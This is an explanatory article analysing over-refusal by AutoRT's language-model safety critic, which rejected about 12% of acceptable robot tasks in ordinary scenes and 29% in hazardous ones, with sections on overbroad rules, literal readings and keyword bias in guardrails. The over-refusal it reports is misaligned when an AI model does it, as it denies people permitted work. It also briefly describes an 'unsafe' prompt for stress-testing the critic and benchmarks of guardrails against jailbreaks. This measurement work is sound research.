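# Over-refusal and lost tasks when safety critics screen robot data collection

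## What does a safety critic do when robots collect their own training data?

A safety critic is a model that reads a proposed robot task and accepts or rejects it before the robot acts. Critics matter most when robots gather their own training data. One model, the task proposer, suggests tasks involving the objects in front of the robot, and the critic checks each one against a robot constitution, a list of rules in plain language. A lax critic lets hazardous tasks through, while a strict one rejects harmless tasks and loses the data they would have produced. Researchers call a high rate of these mistaken rejections over-refusal. Most of the direct evidence comes from *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system of the same name that Google DeepMind ran on a fleet of office robots.

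### Why software has to choose the tasks

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web, but robots have no comparable store of data. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues point out in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) that robot data has to be collected in laboratories through costly human effort. In the talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated the training data of current vision-language models at roughly 100,000 years by converting words and image fragments into time.

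Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, a slow process in which a person steers the robot through a task while the system records. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that two operators worked four eight-hour days, or 64 person-hours, to collect 600 demonstrations containing 24 hours of recorded motion. Preparation, breaks and resetting the scene took up much of the remaining time.

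Letting many robots collect data with few people watching has an obvious appeal. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, in offices, kitchens and cafeterias that other people were using. Ahn and colleagues assumed nothing about the layout of these rooms or the objects in them, so nobody could write the tasks beforehand. Software had to generate tasks from each scene.

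A large language model is fairly good at proposing feasible tasks, but its proposals still need checking. Pairing random verbs with visible objects, which produces instructions like "open keyboard", gave only 39 feasible tasks out of 75. AutoRT's language model, given no particular theme, gave 62 out of 75. About one in six of its proposals was therefore still impossible, and feasible tasks can still be dangerous. One unfiltered proposal in the paper was to unplug a cable from the electronics on a desk, which AutoRT's own rules forbid.

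### How AutoRT arrives at a task

Each robot is an arm on a wheeled base with a camera on its head. The team builds a map of each environment once and copies it to every robot. The map stores the position of each detected object and a numerical encoding of what the object is. The robot begins by driving to a destination drawn at random from this map, with better odds for objects that resemble a fixed list of familiar ones such as cups, sponges and drawers.

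When the robot arrives, a vision-language model (which takes in images and returns text) describes the scene and names five objects in it. In one example, these are soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.

AutoRT then randomly picks a collect policy, the method the robot will use to carry out a task and gather data, before it chooses the task itself. The three policies are teleoperation by a human, a scripted routine that lowers the gripper onto an object and lifts it, and RT-2, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The odds of each depend mainly on how many robots each person supervises. With one supervisor for three robots, AutoRT picks teleoperation less than a third of the time.

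The task proposer is a general language model with no extra training for the job. It receives the object list, the constitution and a request suited to the chosen policy, plus the scene description unless the policy is scripted picking. For teleoperation, the prompt calls for ten creative and dexterous tasks and rules out "boring pick and place". For RT-2, the model proposes ten tasks from a few templates, such as moving one object near another or closing a drawer. For scripted picking, it proposes three tasks, each consisting of the word "pick" and an object.

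The critic, another prompted language model, then screens each proposed task. Ahn and colleagues call this step affordance filtering, after the robotics term for what a robot is able to do in its surroundings. The critic's prompt repeats the constitution, summarises what each collect policy can do and gives fourteen worked examples. For each task, the critic returns either the name of a collect policy or the word "reject" with a reason. In the worked examples, "close drawer" goes to RT-2, and "peel the banana" is rejected because it takes two hands.

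The critic's prompt includes neither the camera image nor the scene description, so the critic judges only a line of text. A task that mentions a knife reads the same whether the knife is steel or a plastic toy, unless the proposer specified which.

From the accepted tasks, AutoRT keeps those whose label matches the policy it drew earlier and picks one at random. In the paper's example, the policy was teleoperation and there were five proposed tasks. The critic assigned two to teleoperation and two to RT-2, and rejected the fifth because the robot has only one arm. AutoRT then picked one of the two teleoperation tasks. A good task can therefore be left out of an episode (one recorded attempt) without being rejected. After the attempt, AutoRT scores the recording on how much it differs from earlier data, and the cycle starts again.

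The critic is one of several safeguards. The robots pause when the force on a joint passes a threshold. Each robot has a physical stop button, and a supervisor keeps every robot in sight unless the workspace is barricaded. Staff remove unsafe objects from the rooms in advance, and a teleoperator reviews each generated task before demonstrating it. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), explains that the layers are needed because correct prompting and self-critique cannot guarantee safety by themselves. An error by the critic therefore need not cause an accident, and the scenes it evaluates already contain fewer hazards.

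### The rules, and the single label for breaking them

AutoRT's constitution is short. In substance it has three groups of rules:

- **Foundational rules.** The robot may not injure a human being. It must protect itself, and it must obey people, except where obedience would conflict with the other two.
- **Safety rules.** The robot attempts nothing that involves humans, animals or living things, and it does not touch sharp objects or electrical ones.
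- **Embodiment rules.** The robot lifts nothing heavier than a book and attempts nothing that needs two arms, such as opening a bottle.

A further line leaves room for an optional human command, for example to collect gardening tasks.

The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with two changes. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues cut that clause because their robots had little power to prevent harm and they did not want to bias them towards doing nothing. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because they thought people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people.

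People wrote these rules by hand. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), treats that as a weakness because a handwritten list covers unusual hazards poorly. Broad categories are one way to cover more of them. "Sharp objects" includes blades that nobody thought to list, but also blunt-tipped craft scissors.

The critic uses the same label to reject unsafe tasks and tasks the robot can't do. In the worked examples, it rejects "pick person" because that would break the rule against harm, putting a new jug in the water cooler because the jug is too heavy, and "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not a real object. The paper's evaluation also combines the two categories, since its labels record whether a task is both safe and feasible to collect.

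AutoRT's rejection counts do not measure caution alone, because they also include harmless tasks that the robot cannot do. Trying to open a bottle with one arm counts as the same kind of error as reaching for a knife. The critic often cites a rule by number when it gives its reasons, so anyone with the logs could separate the two kinds of rejection, but the published totals combine them.

### Counting a critic's errors

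A critic's decisions are judged against those of human labellers, who count a task as acceptable if they consider it safe and feasible to collect. In a hypothetical example, a proposer produces 100 tasks, labellers find 80 of them acceptable, and a critic then sorts all 100 as follows.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Unacceptable tasks | 4 | 16 | 20 |
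| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The critic rejects 12 of the acceptable tasks, or 15%. These are false rejections, and a high rate of them is called over-refusal. The critic also accepts 4 unacceptable tasks, which are called misses.

Recall is the share of unacceptable tasks that the critic rejects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Rejection precision is the share of rejected tasks that were unacceptable, here 16 of 28, or 57%. Task yield is the number of acceptable tasks the critic approves per 100 proposed, here 68.

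Recall leaves out the top row of the table. A critic that rejected all 100 tasks would have 100% recall, with a rejection precision of 20% and a yield of zero. The share of acceptable tasks among those the critic lets through can also mislead. In the example, acceptable tasks rise from 80% of the proposals to 94% of the tasks let through (68 of 72), which looks like a clear improvement, but the critic also rejected 12 usable tasks. Ahn and colleagues report a similar rise for AutoRT, from 88% to 93%, and we can't tell from those two percentages alone how many good tasks were rejected.

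A stricter critic rejects tasks at a lower level of suspected risk. AutoRT has no direct setting for strictness because its critic returns a label rather than a probability. Its strictness depends instead on the wording of the rules, the worked examples and the choice of language model. Throughput is the number of episodes a fleet collects per robot-hour or per hour of human supervision. It doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to task yield, because a robot attempts only one task per episode, however many the critic accepts.

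### Two kinds of over-refusal

A critic can reject a harmless task by misapplying a sound rule. For example, it might reject "pick up the sponge" under a rule against lifting anything heavier than a book. Any labeller would mark that rejection as false, because a sponge is lighter than a book.

A safety critic can also reject a harmless task because it correctly applies a rule that is too broad. Ahn and colleagues set up scenes with hazardous objects and prompted the proposer to suggest unsafe tasks. One of the milder suggestions was to arrange a pair of scissors and a fire extinguisher neatly on a table. The critic rejected it, citing the rule on sharp objects for the scissors and the rule on weight for the extinguisher. Both citations follow the text of the constitution, but it is much less clear that straightening the scissors would have hurt anybody. A narrower rule, against cutting or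 against handling blades near people, would have allowed that half of the task.

The rule on living things is worded more broadly than intended. Read literally, it forbids watering a plant, because a plant is a living thing. Yet the worked examples in the critic's own prompt include a task to pour a kettle into a plant, which the model answer passes to a teleoperator as "water the plants". A critic that applied the rule literally would reject this task, even though the example accepts it.

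Error counts are sure to include rejections that misapply a rule, but whether they include rejections under an overbroad rule depends on the labellers' standard. If the labellers judge by common sense, they will call the scissors task acceptable and record a false rejection. If they judge by the constitution, they will call the task unacceptable and count the rejection as correct, which raises both recall and rejection precision. Ahn and colleagues had each task labelled as safe and feasible or not, but they do not specify how closely the labels followed the written rules. A constitution could therefore rule out a good deal of harmless work and still produce few recorded false rejections.

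Some tasks are lost before they reach the critic. AutoRT puts the same rules in the proposer's prompt, with a statement that the proposer will leave out any task that violates them. When the proposer follows an overbroad rule, it never proposes the tasks that rule excludes, so they don't appear in any table of the critic's decisions.

### Later systems

Few later systems have a critic that judges what a task means. In SOAR, which Zhou and colleagues ran on five tabletop arms in 2024, a vision-language model chooses tasks from a list that people wrote for each scene. It checks only feasibility, such as whether the green block is already in the bowl, and plexiglass barriers keep objects from falling off the table. In Zetta-RSR (November 2026), people chose ten fixed everyday tasks, including closing a laptop and charging a phone, both of which AutoRT's electrical rule would forbid. Its "failure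 critic" checks for problems during execution, such as an empty gripper after a grasp, and Zheng and colleagues report no check on the meaning of tasks. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also has a model choose feasible tasks from a predefined library. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, has a model invent short tabletop tasks, sometimes overnight with nobody present. Its safety filter limits the arm's joints and workspace, and the example prompt contains no rules about hazards.

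## How many acceptable tasks did AutoRT's critic reject?

AutoRT's critic rejected about 12% of the acceptable tasks in ordinary office scenes and about 29% in scenes that the researchers had stocked with hazards. Ahn and colleagues did not report either figure. They judged the critic mainly by its recall, because they preferred too many rejections to too few. These two rates, and every false-rejection rate below, are derived by subtraction from the counts in their paper.

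### The audit of 259 tasks

Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the proposer had generated for a sample of 64 scenes. They judged 228 acceptable and thought the critic should have rejected the other 31. The critic let through 214 tasks, of which 200 were acceptable, so it rejected 28 acceptable tasks. It rejected 45 tasks in all, so the other 17 were unacceptable, which matches the paper's reported recall of 17 out of 31.

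| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unacceptable tasks | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

AutoRT's critic rejected 28 of 228 acceptable tasks, a false-rejection rate of 12%. Only 17 of its 45 rejections were correct (38% precision), so it rejected more acceptable tasks than unacceptable ones. Its recall was 55%, meaning it missed nearly half of the unacceptable tasks. Screening reduced the yield from 88 acceptable tasks per 100 proposed to 77.

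The critic was more than four times as likely to reject an unacceptable task as an acceptable one. But acceptable tasks outnumbered unacceptable ones by seven to one, so even with a modest error rate on acceptable tasks, the critic rejected more of them than it did unacceptable tasks.

The published rise in acceptable tasks, from 88% to 93%, barely reflects this loss. If the critic had rejected the same 17 bad tasks and no good ones, the share would have been 228 out of 242, or 94%. Losing 28 usable tasks therefore lowered the published figure by less than one percentage point.

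The 12% is also an average over different kinds of task. The sample has an average of only four tasks per scene, which suggests that most of the 64 scenes used scripted picking, with its three proposals rather than ten. A critic probably has few reasons to reject simple picking tasks. If the false rejections were concentrated among the more inventive teleoperation tasks, the rate for those tasks would be well above 12%, but the paper doesn't break down the 28 false rejections by collect policy.

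Ahn and colleagues do explain the 14 misses, which all arose when AutoRT was generating tasks for teleoperation. They blame the prompt, which pushes the proposer towards highly varied tasks. In this sample, the critic missed nothing among the tasks generated for the scripted routine or for RT-2, the two policies that run without a person steering. The teleoperators refused all 14 tasks, so a human check caught every miss in the audit. The paper describes no comparable check on rejected tasks that could have recovered the 28 acceptable ones.

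### Five scenes full of hazards

In a second experiment, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They changed the proposer's and critic's prompts to see how much the constitution mattered in each prompt.

The proposer had three prompts, all of them versions of the teleoperation prompt:

- **Constitutional.** This is AutoRT's normal prompt, with the rules included.
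- **Minimal.** This drops the rules and keeps the rest, including the request for creative and dexterous tasks.
- **Unsafe.** This also drops the rules, casts the model as a robot with the job of disassembling an office, and suggests tasks such as breaking a window or poking a person with a pen.

Each prompt produced 50 tasks, except the unsafe one, which produced 49. Two critics then screened each set, one with the constitution in its prompt and one without.

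The paper gives the number of acceptable tasks before and after each critic, so the number rejected is again the difference. With the constitution in both prompts, the proposer produced 50 tasks, of which 35 were acceptable. The critic passed 30, of which 25 were acceptable. It therefore rejected 20 tasks, 10 of which were acceptable.

| Proposer's prompt | Critic | Acceptable tasks rejected | Unacceptable tasks rejected | Acceptable tasks left |
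|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Without rules | 2 of 13 (15%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 11 |
| Unsafe | With rules | 0 of 13 (0%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 13 |
| Minimal | Without rules | 4 of 9 (44%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 5 |
| Minimal | With rules | 1 of 9 (11%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 8 |
| Constitutional | Without rules | 9 of 35 (26%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 26 |
| Constitutional | With rules | 10 of 35 (29%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 25 |

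One entry here differs from the paper. For the constitution in both prompts, Ahn and colleagues print a recall of "26/39 = 67%". That fraction can't be right, because only 15 of the 50 proposals were unacceptable. The counts before and after filtering imply 10/15, which is also 67%. The fraction 26/39 belongs one row up and one column to the left, where it is the share of tasks let through by the critic without rules that were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues most likely copied it by mistake but kept the correct percentage.

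The false-rejection rate of 29% is more than double the 12% in the ordinary scenes, although both results come from AutoRT with its rules in both prompts. The reason may be the hazardous surroundings or the type of task, or both. All the proposals in this experiment were inventive teleoperation tasks, and most of those in the audit probably weren't. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, their results can't separate the explanations.

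### How much of the loss came from the rules?

The constitution doesn't seem to account for most of the 10 acceptable tasks the critic rejected. Without the constitution in its prompt, the critic still rejected 9 of the same 35 acceptable tasks, and it caught only 2 of the 15 unacceptable ones. With the constitution added, it rejected one more acceptable task and eight more unacceptable ones.

The results for the other proposals were similar. Across all three prompts, the critic without rules rejected 15 of 57 acceptable tasks and 18 of 92 unacceptable ones. Adding rules slightly reduced the number of acceptable tasks rejected, to 11, and increased the number of unacceptable tasks rejected to 79, raising recall from 20% to 86%.

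This comparison needs some caution because the paper doesn't list which acceptable tasks each critic rejected. The 9 and the 10 may not be mostly the same tasks, since the rules could have saved some tasks and lost others, leaving the totals nearly equal.

The critic without rules also had more guidance than its description suggests. Ahn and colleagues removed the constitution from its prompt but left the fourteen worked examples unchanged, and several of those still cite the missing rules by number. For instance, the rejections of the water jug, the banana and "pick person" state which rule was broken and why, so a model could easily infer those three rules. Remnants of the constitution may therefore have caused some of the critic's 9 false rejections.

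No worked example mentions the rules on sharp or electrical objects, so the comparison is cleaner for those two rules. The paper prints both critics' replies to ten tasks in a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher. The critic without rules rejected only one task, moving a table. It assigned the teleoperator to cut paper, cut string and open a package with the scissors. The critic with rules rejected nine of the ten and cited the rule on sharp objects for every task involving the scissors.

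### What the labels counted as acceptable

Those ten tasks are also evidence of how closely the labellers followed the written rules. They came from the unsafe prompt, under which the critic with rules rejected 34 tasks, and the labellers marked all 34 unacceptable. If the ten printed tasks are among the 49 in the experiment, the labellers must have marked all nine of the rejected ones as unacceptable.

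Some of the nine tasks look harmless, such as cutting a piece of string, moving the fire extinguisher to a safety cabinet, and arranging the scissors and extinguisher neatly on a table. A labeller using common sense alone would probably have accepted at least one of these. The labels make more sense if the labellers were applying the constitution.

This could affect every rate in this section. If the labels do follow the constitution, the 12% and the 29% leave out harmless tasks that break an overbroad rule, and the true share of harmless tasks that the critic rejected is probably higher. Such labels would also favour the critic with rules, because correctly applying a rule that the labellers also apply would rarely count as a false rejection. The finding that rules caused little of the loss would then hold only for tasks that the constitution allows, since the experiment would not measure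 the loss of tasks that it forbids unnecessarily.

Labels like these are also partly a matter of opinion. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, addressed this by having people vote on whether an instruction was undesirable. Ahn and colleagues do not report how many people labelled each AutoRT task or how often they agreed. The audit found only 28 false rejections, so changing a few disputed labels would noticeably change the rate.

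### Rules for the proposer raised the yield

A fleet loses tasks when a critic uses rules to reject proposals, but in AutoRT, giving the same rules to the proposer roughly tripled the number of usable tasks. Adding the constitution to the proposer's minimal prompt raised the number of acceptable proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. After the critic screened the proposals using the rules, 25 acceptable tasks remained with the constitution in the proposer's prompt and 8 without it.

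Part of this gain may again come from how the tasks were labeled. The labels follow the constitution, so a proposer given the constitution will score better on them, even where the tasks it avoids would have done no harm. Still, an increase from 18% to 70% is large, and a fleet operator who intends to enforce the rules anyway benefits from giving them to the proposer, because otherwise most proposals in scenes like these would be rejected.

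As the proposer suggests fewer unacceptable tasks, mistakes make up a larger share of the critic's rejections. In the hazardous scenes, when the proposer had the minimal prompt, the critic with rules rejected 35 unacceptable tasks and 1 acceptable one, a rejection precision of 97%. Precision fell to 50% when the proposer had the constitution too. In the ordinary scenes, where 88% of proposals were acceptable before screening, it was 38%.

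Recall also fell across the same three settings, from 85% to 67% to 55%, probably because the proposer had stopped suggesting the most blatant violations and left the critic with harder cases. The critic's filtering was therefore least useful in the setting closest to everyday data collection.

On their project page, Ahn and colleagues summarize the results for hazardous scenes by comparing 83% valid tasks with the constitution to 18% without it. Both percentages are correct. The 83% is 25 tasks out of 30, but the same proposer without the critic had 35 acceptable tasks out of 50, or 70%. The critic raised the acceptable share by 13 points and removed 10 acceptable tasks.

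### How precise are these rates?

The samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the textbook formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, among others, which is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson intervals for AutoRT's counts are as follows.

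| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections, ordinary scenes | 28 of 228 | 12% | 9–17% |
| Recall, ordinary scenes | 17 of 31 | 55% | 38–71% |
| Rejection precision, ordinary scenes | 17 of 45 | 38% | 25–52% |
| False rejections, hazardous scenes, rules in both prompts | 10 of 35 | 29% | 16–45% |
| False rejections, hazardous scenes, rules for the proposer only | 9 of 35 | 26% | 14–42% |

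The last two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the one-task difference between the critics doesn't by itself show that their rejection rates differ. The rate of zero under the unsafe prompt comes from only 13 acceptable tasks, so it is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat every task as an independent test of the critic. Tasks from one scene involve the same few objects, so a critic that wrongly rejects one task may well reject others for the same reason. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the sample size by a design effect of 1 + ρ(B − 1). B is the average number of tasks per scene, and ρ is the share of the variation in the critic's errors that lies between scenes rather than within them. When there are few scenes, a second correction widens the interval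 further.

Nobody has published ρ for AutoRT, but Anglin's simulations used about 0.1 to represent moderate clustering, which is a reasonable value for illustration. The ordinary scenes have between three and four acceptable tasks each, so the design effect is about 1.26 and the interval for the 12% rate widens only slightly, to 8–18%. The hazardous scenes have seven acceptable tasks each when the proposer has the constitution, so the design effect is 1.6. There are also only five of these scenes, and correcting for both the clustering and the small number of scenes widens the interval for the 29% rate to roughly 10–58%.

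The audit therefore supports a fairly firm estimate that the critic rejected between one in twelve and one in five or six acceptable tasks in ordinary scenes. For hazardous scenes, it shows little more than that the critic rejected a sizeable share. The evidence that giving the proposer the rules raised its share of acceptable proposals is stronger. That share was 18% without the rules and 70% with them, and the intervals, with the same corrections, are about 6–45% and 43–88%, which overlap only slightly.

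AutoRT's published counts combine rejections for danger with rejections for infeasibility, so a larger sample wouldn't separate the two. In this sample, the critic could have rejected anywhere from zero to 12% of acceptable tasks on safety grounds.

The figures are also old. Google DeepMind announced AutoRT on 4 January 2024, so the critic ran on a language model from 2023 or earlier, and newer models can catch far more. In *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a test of models that generate video of robots at work, a newer vision-language model screened robot instructions alongside an image of the scene, which AutoRT's critic did not have. The newer model rejected 87% of the instructions in the counterfactual set and 97% of those in the adversarial set. Those instructions did not come from robot data collection, and both figures are closer to recall than to a false-rejection rate.

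## Why do critics reject harmless tasks?

Ahn and colleagues did not publish the critic's reasons for the 28 false rejections in ordinary scenes, so any explanation has to draw on the critic's prompt, its ten printed verdicts and tests of other systems. Robot critics are known to have rejected harmless tasks because a rule was too broad or the critic applied it too literally. Poor scene descriptions, alarming words, outdated hardware limits and chance could also cause false rejections, but most of the evidence for these causes comes from chatbots and simulations.

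### Rules that name objects instead of hazards

Scissors are dangerous when someone cuts with them or carries them carelessly, but AutoRT's ban on sharp objects also forbids putting a closed pair in a drawer. In practice, the critic refused to let a robot arrange scissors neatly on a table.

The ban on living things can conflict with the constitution's optional human command. When Ahn and colleagues set that command to "collect gardening tasks", the proposer suggested watering the plants, removing dead leaves and moving a potted plant into better sunlight. A critic that applied the ban literally would reject all three. The constitution ranks human orders below the rules against injuring people and endangering the robot, but it doesn't rank them against the ban on living things. The ban on electrical objects may also conflict with a worked example in the critic's prompt, which accepts putting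 beans into a coffee grinder, usually an electrical appliance.

It is only plausible that AutoRT lost gardening tasks this way, since Ahn and colleagues scored those proposals before the critic screened them.

Narrower rules would help most here, but they depend on better perception, because the critic would have to know whether the scissors are closed and who is nearby. A model that followed instructions more faithfully could reject more harmless tasks, because the ban as written rules out watering a plant.

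Rules written by a model can also be too broad. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues describe one such rule, that a robot should avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". They point out that this would severely limit the robot's independence, though a healthcare facility might want it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* that RoboSafe, a guardrail whose safety conditions come from a language model, blocked most of the harmless household tasks in simulation.

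### Rules applied without common sense

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a constitution-checking agent live. They connected a Gemini model to a video call, gave it a machine-written constitution and asked it about objects on a table. Some instructions named no objects, so the agent had to look at the video. One told it to use the left-hand tool on whatever lay on the board. When the tool was a knife and a hand lay on the board, the agent correctly found that this violated entry 29, on harming living things.

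The agent also objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as a fragile item under entry 35, and to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing under entry 29.

Sermanet and colleagues accept that the banana verdict was a failure of common sense. They defend the egg verdict as "a moral judgment on which humans themselves are not all in agreement", since some people think it unethical to use animals for food. They propose that people amend the constitution to fit the values of the group that will use it.

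That defence is only partly convincing. People do disagree about eating eggs, but the agent objected that the egg was alive, and an ordinary shop egg is unfertilised. A group that opposed using animal products could agree with the verdict but would need a different rule to justify it.

These two cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. An exception for preparing food would fix both, but no list of exceptions can cover everything. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that follows Asimov's first law literally and refuses to perform a life-saving operation because it "may not injure a human being". They conclude that a constitution needs a model with enough common sense to interpret it. Better models are therefore the main remedy for cases like the banana, but they can't settle a moral disagreement about the egg.

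### Descriptions that misname what is there

In AutoRT, one model describes the scene, a second proposes a task from that description, and the critic then reads the task. Ahn and colleagues warn that invented objects and motion blur can cause failures that spread through this chain. If the first model described a toy phone as a phone and the second proposed picking it up, the critic would apply the rule on electrical objects to a toy. Such mix-ups could happen because the team scattered more than 100 extra objects, including plastic toys, around the buildings to vary the tasks. The worked examples accept "grab the teddy bear", but "grab the bear" would sound like a task involving an animal.

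Misnamed objects could plausibly lead critics to reject harmless tasks, but this has not been demonstrated. None of the ten printed verdicts shows a misnamed object, and Ahn and colleagues report no count of such errors.

One obvious remedy, giving the critic the camera image, has had mixed results so far. When Wang and colleagues added images to two guardrails in simulated homes, the guardrails raised fewer false alarms but let more attacks through. If the images had simply improved the guardrails' understanding, both kinds of error should have fallen. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects biases the guardrail towards a safe verdict.

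A model can also have good evidence and fail to use it. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of robots working with connected household devices, the highest-scoring model shut off the water even after capturing a tipped can, which pointed to a harmless spill. Wrongful interventions were generally more common than missed ones. Better perception would keep a model from mistaking a toy phone for a real one, but the model must also use the evidence when deciding whether to intervene.

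### Alarming words

A critic might reject "kill the lights" or "shoot the paper ball into the bin" because of the verb. Chatbots make this mistake. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question worded like a violent one. Researchers call this lexical overfitting, which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) defines as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning.

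Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that contain a particular word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, only the answers to requests containing one chosen word, such as "kill", "steal" or "shoot", included an explicit refusal. The other answers gave reasons without a refusal statement. The paper then tested the versions on 250 harmless requests, 50 for each of five words. Each version complied less often with requests containing its own word, while its responses to the other requests hardly changed.

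The words don't have to sound dangerous. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied classifiers that screen requests to chatbots. They scored each word *w* in the training data by its association with a label *y*, either "harmful" or "safe":

p(*w*, *y*) × log[p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*)]

A word scores high for a label when it is common and appears under that label more often than chance would predict. The researchers took the 100 words most associated with "harmful" and randomly combined between 1 and 100 of them into strings. The strings meant nothing, so the classifiers should have accepted them. Two classifiers, WildGuard and NemoGuard, generally rejected more strings as the strings grew longer.

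Harmful examples in WildGuard's training data tend to be commands and safe ones tend to be questions, so words such as "write" and "create" became associated with harm. This could be a problem for robots, whose tasks are nearly all commands.

Removing the bias can also make a classifier miss more harmful requests. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each request, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted a share of the shuffled version's score from the original score. The strongest correction for harmful keywords raised WildGuard's average rejection precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%. The keywords had caused false rejections, but they had also helped the classifier catch harmful requests.

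The evidence from robots points more towards missed harm than over-refusal. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) paired each of five simulated kitchen tasks with harmless and harmful reasons. Three text classifiers, including WildGuard, flagged at least 92% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, at most 6% of those that only implied it, and none of the harmless ones. The commands alone therefore didn't trigger rejections. But the harmless reasons didn't share the vocabulary of the harmful ones, so the experiment didn't test harmless instructions that contain harmful-sounding words, such as "kill the lights".

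*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents controlling simulated household robots. The agents refused 41% of tasks that would bring heat into contact with a named living victim, but only 7% of poisoning tasks, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. All of these tasks were hazardous, so the result again measures missed hazards, not refusals of harmless tasks.

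Keyword bias is well demonstrated in text classifiers but only plausible in robot critics. The verdicts printed in the AutoRT paper offer some evidence against it. Without the constitution in its prompt, the critic sent tasks containing "scissors" and "cut" to a teleoperator, so those words alone did not cause rejection.

Rewriting the constitution would do little about a bias that comes from training. A better model might compare a harmless reading of a task with a harmful one before deciding, as LR-Guard does. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained this text classifier on the same data as WildGuard. The two scored about the same on that dataset's test, on a measure combining recall and precision. They did not test LR-Guard on robot tasks, so its value for a fleet is unknown.

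### Limits of the robot's body

AutoRT's critic rejects "peel the banana" because the task takes two hands. The rejection is correct for a robot with one arm, but it becomes a false rejection if an operator copies the constitution to a robot with two arms.

The same laboratory has since moved to newer hardware. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could transfer skills between the ALOHA 2 robot, a humanoid called Apollo and a two-armed Franka robot. Google DeepMind (2026) showed Gemini Robotics 2 working on further robots with very different shapes and sensors. The rule "this robot only has one arm" would be wrong for many of these machines. However, no published case shows a fleet losing tasks to an outdated limit, so this cause is plausible but not demonstrated.

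Descriptions of software can become outdated too. The critic's prompt summarises what the learned policy RT-2 can do, so an operator who installs a more capable policy has to update that summary.

Better rules would largely solve this problem. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) states limits separately for each robot. One example allows 10 kg per arm, requires two arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids anything heavier. These figures are much clearer than AutoRT's "heavier than a book", and an operator can replace them when the hardware changes.

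Models still have trouble applying such limits. When Jindal and colleagues showed models an image and asked them to point to objects that met the robot's constraints, the models broke the constraints in 39% to 75% of cases. The models did better when allowed to reason more before answering. The measure counts only forbidden choices, so it doesn't show how often a model left out an object the robot could handle.

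### Chance and phrasing

In another trial of the live test, Sermanet and colleagues' agent allowed the user to cut a banana and gave a violation score of 0%. The two banana verdicts are inconsistent, and the cause could be the image, the instruction or chance. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much chance affects the decisions of four fairly small chat models. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with different temperatures and random seeds. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, produced more than one kind of decision (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where the models always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% of the requests produced more than one kind. Some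 of those changes came from the model that classified the answers.

In Larsen's tests, decisions varied most where the harm was ambiguous, especially in requests for copyrighted text. By analogy, a robot critic's decisions may vary more for tidying scissors than for picking up a sponge. But Larsen didn't test harmless requests or robot critics, so the rates don't apply directly to them.

The wording of the prompt also affects refusals. In *Look Before You Jump In*, a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals of hazardous tasks from 27% to 37%. That was an improvement, but it shows that one added instruction can make an agent stricter.

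Running the critic several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but only if the critic usually judges the task correctly. If it wrongly rejects a harmless task 30% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority vote of three would reject the task about 22% of the time, and a vote of nine about 10%. If it wrongly rejects the task 70% of the time, a vote of three raises that to 78%. Repeated checks therefore can't correct an overbroad rule or a consistent misreading.

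## Do newer robot critics still over-refuse?

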